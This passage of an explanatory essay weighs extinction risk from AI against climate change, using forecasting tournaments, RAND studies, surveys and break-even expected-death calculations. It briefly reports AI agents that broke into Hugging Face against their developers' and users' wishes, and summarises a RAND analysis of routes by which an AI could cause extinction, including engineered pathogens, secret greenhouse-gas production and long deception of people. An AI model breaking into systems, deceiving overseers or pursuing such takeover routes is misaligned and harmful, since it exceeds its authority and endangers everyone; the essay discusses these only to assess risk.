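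Benjamin Hilton's 2022 version of the profile used a direct extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000. He guessed that the indirect contribution was at most ten times larger, or about 1 in 1,000. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the two numbers are unrelated.

They are right that the factor of ten has no clear basis. Hilton's better argument is that someone who fears climate change will lead to a pandemic can usually achieve more by preparing for pandemics than by cutting emissions, because most of the ways a pandemic could start have nothing to do with warming. The expert panel on armed conflict similarly ranked climate low among the causes of war within countries. But this reasoning only helps people choose what to work on, and does not show that the indirect risk is small.

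Some defenders of very low estimates of extinction risk from climate change have cited the IPCC's claim to have allowed for unknown errors, but a forum comment on *Climate change* points out that the passage concerns only how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide. The chance of extinction also depends on food, trade and war, where researchers could have overlooked a great deal.

### Arguments for putting climate change first

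Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in September 2026 that AI was taking everyone's attention. She argued that climate change is the more concrete danger because it is already killing people, and cited that summer's heatwaves in Europe and an avalanche in Nepal, as Harlan reported. The World Health Organization has projected that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, through undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat.

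These deaths are a good reason to trust estimates of climate harm more than estimates of AI harm, but they do not show which danger is larger. Hydrogen bombs have never killed anyone in war, yet few people consider them a minor threat. Stokes's argument is strongest as a complaint about neglect, since governments could prevent many climate deaths now with measures they already understand.

Some climate scientists also reject the assumption that warming has a known, bearable upper limit. Bill Gates argued in 2025 that climate change would not wipe out humanity and that people would still be able to thrive in most places. Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen replied, in effect, that nobody knows this. She told Harlan that most human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures and that people might lose control of warming. Her point weakens any claim that climate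 risk is precisely understood, but it does not include a probability to compare with Ord's.

Other writers attack the case for ranking AI risk first without necessarily making one for climate change. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. He thinks journalists let the industry set the terms of the debate because they assume that people who build a technology understand its dangers best. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

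Ball's own examples include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned of human extinction from AI long before ChatGPT existed, so it is hard to credit the idea mainly to the industry. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, makes a more convincing criticism in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026). He was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, was developing many of these fears. He says too many people now interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. If so, their high estimates after the Hugging Face intrusion partly reflect the estimates they already held. The same could be true of sceptics who saw nothing new in the incident.

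*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) dismisses the idea of an imminent AI apocalypse and considers the reckless expansion of computing a bigger threat. So far, however, emissions from that expansion have added little to warming.

### Refusing to choose

António Guterres named AI, the climate crisis and inequality as existential threats without ranking them. A UN secretary-general has good reason not to, because a single global ranking would have to weigh one country's disaster against another's. A small island state may lose its territory to the sea whatever happens to AI, while a country that depends on call centres may fear automation more.

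Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks talk of p(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends civilisation, takes attention from what he calls p(crisis). In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), he defines p(crisis) as the near-certainty that AI will soon contribute to dangerous events such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disruption of financial markets. This is useful advice for a government with a four-year term, but governments don't have to choose between the two risks. A nearly certain crisis may do far less harm than an unlikely extinction, and better computer security could reduce the chance of both.

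Two writers in Breakthrough Journal argue that AI safety researchers have focused too much on extinction and too little on catastrophes that would leave survivors, such as an AI-assisted nuclear war. They want analysts to examine each route to disaster in detail instead of attaching a number to the result. The writers claim no expertise in AI, and the journal's publisher has long criticised environmental predictions of doom.

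They are less convincing when they dismiss "misalignment", the worry that AI systems act against people's wishes, as incoherent. They note that people use the word both for a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and for one that disobeys its instructions. That shows the word needs a narrower definition. Agents that do something neither their developer nor their user wanted, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, are a clear enough case.

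Donald Trump does not rank the dangers either, but his reason is that he dismisses both. According to Harlan, he has called climate change a hoax and said that the people warning about AI are the same ones who recently expected climate change to end the world.

### What forecasting panels found

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt so far to compare such dangers by expert elicitation. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, and 80 experts, mostly on particular dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for good arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity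 within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median estimates for events by 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Months of argument hardly reduced the two groups' disagreement about AI. The tournament also cannot settle whether AI or climate change is the greater threat, because participants forecast future temperatures and the cost of clean energy, but not how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

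*Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* gives a group of superforecasters' combined estimate of a 1% chance that climate change will be a necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, cause of extinction by 2100. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, however, a different group of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at only 1%. Both figures could be right only if almost every route to extinction, including the routes through AI, depended on climate change. More likely, people cannot tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance when they have no experience of either.

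Forecasts on the website Metaculus have similar problems. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks what will be responsible if a global catastrophe occurs. In January 2025, the median forecast gave a 9% chance that the cause would be climate change or attempts to engineer the climate. The average across the 265 forecasters was 21.5%, because a minority gave much higher figures. On another date, the series gave 34% for AI and 6% for climate change, but the figures for just six of the possible causes added up to 105%.

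*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis et al., RAND, 2024), which a 2022 US law required, reviews the evidence on asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It describes how likely and how harmful each might be and how good the evidence is, but does not combine these judgments into a single ranking. It treats AI largely as something that could make the other dangers worse, which makes AI hard to rank against them.

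In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, also of RAND, started from the hypothesis that AI could not kill everyone by any route they could describe, and tried to disprove it. They ruled out nuclear war because existing arsenals are too small to kill everyone. They could not rule out engineered pathogens, although an AI system would probably also have to find isolated survivors. They also could not rule out the secret production of enormous quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases. Any of these plans would require an AI system to want extinction, control important physical equipment, deceive people for a long time and keep running without them.

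Breakthrough Journal asks why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry would not just build more warheads. One answer is that inspectors already watch for the production of bomb material, while nobody watches every chemical plant. Still, the criticism shows how much the result depends on which abilities the researchers imagined the AI having. Vermeer and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their work shows that extinction through AI is hard to rule out, but not whether it is likely.

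### What surveys of leaders and the public show

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations. In August and September 2025, they rated how severe 33 risks would be over the next two years and the next ten. Over two years, extreme weather came fourth and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th. Over ten years, extreme weather came first and AI fifth, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

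The respondents therefore ranked climate change higher at both dates, but the wording of the list affects the result. Climate change appears under several headings, and so do problems that AI might aggravate. Misinformation and disinformation came second over two years, and cyber insecurity came sixth. A respondent who was very worried about AI-made propaganda might have given misinformation a high score and AI itself a modest one. The respondents also answered before the Hugging Face intrusion, and they rated severity in general rather than the chance of extinction.

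Pollsters usually ask the public about the two dangers separately. In the Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), a median of 67% across 25 countries called climate change a major threat to their country. The figure for false information online was 72%, but AI was not on the list. In the same year, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. These results do not show that people fear climate change more, because it is much easier to accept that something is a major threat to one's country than that it might end humanity.

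Answers about extinction may also express a mood. Hilton (2022) notes in *Problem Profile* that in a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 55.7% agreed that "humanity is doomed" when asked about climate change. It is unlikely that more than half were preparing for extinction. Concern also differs from willingness to act. *The wrong apocalypse*, an essay on Substack, cites an Ipsos finding that concern about the climate remains high across 31 countries, but that in every one, fewer people than in 2021 think their own actions matter.

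Polls are poor evidence of how large a danger is, though a government can use them to learn which policies voters might accept and whether a warning has reached them. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. Many people, for example, worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. This tendency could lead the public to overrate the danger of AI, which is new and outside their control, and to underrate that of climate change as hot summers come to seem normal.

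### Objections to extinction probabilities

In *Our house is on fire*, the newsletter writers Bhattacharya and Bera call the common figures of 10 to 25% for an AI catastrophe mathematically unscientific, though they still want people to take them seriously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the point more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past houses, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Extinction through AI has no comparable past cases and no such laws, so they conclude that any stated probability is only a guess.

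Defenders reply that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement. Suppose a government values every life in the world at $10 million and declines to spend $1 billion on an AI safety programme. It is acting as if the programme lowers the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 80 million, since:

$1 billion / (8 billion × $10 million) = 1 / 80 million

It is better to state that assumption openly, so that others can challenge it. But the same calculation also supports the critics, because almost any programme, however badly designed, would pass such an easy test. The calculation therefore does not help a government choose between programmes.

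The numbers also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage. It asked others for odds and showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. The typical answer was a few per cent in the first group and less than 1 in 10 million in the second. Experts are more used to small probabilities, but the contradictory 1% estimates from superforecasters suggest that the way a question is asked can affect their answers too.

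Another objection is that people who expect disaster are more likely to study it. Surveys of a wider group of researchers only partly answer this. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But most of those invited did not reply, and writing papers about AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society. Many specialists also disagree with such figures. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI system escaping from one.

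The accuracy of the tournament's short-term forecasts does not show which group to trust about extinction risk by 2100. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked those forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it that July. But participants who made better short-term forecasts did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction, and predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting whether it will kill anyone.

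These objections are good reasons to ignore the difference between a 10% and a 15% chance of extinction, but not to treat the chance as zero, which would also be a guess. Rough estimates may still be useful if most of their range supports the same decision.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 300,000 people a year for 75 years, a figure invented for this example but close to the World Health Organization's projection for climate change. It would kill:

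300,000 × 75 = 22.5 million people

Suppose another hazard may kill all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise kills nobody. The two have the same expected number of deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) when the chance of extinction is:

22.5 million / 8 billion = 0.28%

Measured by expected deaths, AI is a worse threat than climate change if the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 0.28%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the experts' 3% and Ord's 1 in 10 are all above that threshold. A sceptic who sees a 0.01% chance of AI killing all 8 billion people would expect 800,000 deaths from it and should rank climate change far higher.

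The break-even point rises if the first hazard kills more people. R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimated that about 4 °C of warming would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100. That toll would raise the break-even point to about 1%, above the superforecasters' figure but below the experts'. Most projections now put warming well below 4 °C, so 83 million is probably too high, although it counts only deaths from temperature.

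The first calculation also leaves out the worst climate outcomes. Ord's 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe would add as many as 8 million expected deaths. If climate change were responsible for a tenth of the experts' 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and such a catastrophe killed 800 million people, that would add another 6.4 million. These additions would bring the total to 36.9 million and the break-even point to 0.46%, slightly above the superforecasters' estimate for AI.

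But AI could also kill many people without causing extinction. The superforecasters' figures leave a 1.75% chance of such a catastrophe. At 800 million deaths, it would add 14 million expected deaths to the 30.4 million from extinction, for a total of 44.4 million. AI would be ahead again, but by much less than the errors in any of these estimates. The same method would put AI far ahead using the experts' figures, since their 3% chance of extinction alone amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

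### Time and future generations

The ranking can also depend on how far ahead analysts look. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, all of it within the next 15 years, because people will have learned to control it by then. The expected death toll is 8 million. A steady hazard that kills 300,000 people a year would kill 4.5 million over those 15 years, so AI ranks first. Over 75 years, the steady hazard would kill 22.5 million people and rank first. If AI instead remained too weak to be dangerous for the first 15 years, the steady hazard would rank first over that period too.

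*Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers AI at least as dangerous as climate change and likely to arrive much sooner. It compares possible dates for very capable AI with the earliest dates for various climate tipping points. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's respondents expected AI to matter far more in ten years than in two.

Governments should not necessarily deal with AI first, even if the threat from it arrives sooner. Warming in the 2060s depends partly on power stations that companies are building now, so preventing a later disaster can require action just as early. An early AI catastrophe would make climate policy irrelevant, but it may not happen.

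People who care about future generations have a further reason to put AI first. If extinction also prevented 100 billion people from ever living, and each of those lives counted as much as one today, the break-even point would fall from 0.28% to:

22.5 million / 108 billion = 0.02%

If the future that extinction would prevent is long enough, deaths short of extinction hardly affect the ranking, which depends almost entirely on which hazard is more likely to end humanity. Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change then make AI the greater threat by a factor of 100. By the same reasoning, even a 1 in 1,000 chance makes climate change an enormous problem, far worse than it would seem from its 22.5 million deaths alone.

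Some philosophers reject the premise that preventing future lives is a loss, because someone who never exists cannot miss anything. Others accept it but object that, if the future is large enough, even a tiny, unreliable probability of losing it would outweigh any number of certain deaths. Concern for future people can also be a reason to rank climate change higher, because seas will keep rising for centuries after emissions stop and will affect people who had no say in causing the rise.

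### What extra effort would achieve

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) ranks problems by how much additional work would achieve, given what everyone else is already doing, so a larger danger can rank below a smaller one. Climate change ranks lower by this standard than it would by size alone, because governments and companies already invest more than $2 trillion a year in clean energy. Spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of that.

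Suppose AI has a 0.2% chance of causing human extinction, which amounts to 16 million expected deaths, and climate change is expected to cause 22.5 million. If another $1 billion for AI safety lowered the extinction risk by a twentieth, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If the same money, added to $2 trillion of climate spending, lowered climate deaths by 1 part in 2,000, it would save 11,250. AI safety would then be the better investment, even though climate change was expected to kill more people.

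The calculation depends on the invented figure of a twentieth. If nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, another billion dollars may achieve nothing, while the same sum spent on clinics, cooling and flood warnings in poor countries could save far more than 11,250 people. Hinton fears AI more because its remedy is unclear, but that is also a reason to doubt that extra money would help. This uncertainty supports research into remedies more than large spending on any one of them.

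Some measures against AI risk and climate change also barely compete for money. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents costs the public little and takes nothing from the budget for flood defences. Governments need a ranking mainly when they have to choose between the two risks, such as when they divide a research budget or decide which to put first at a summit.
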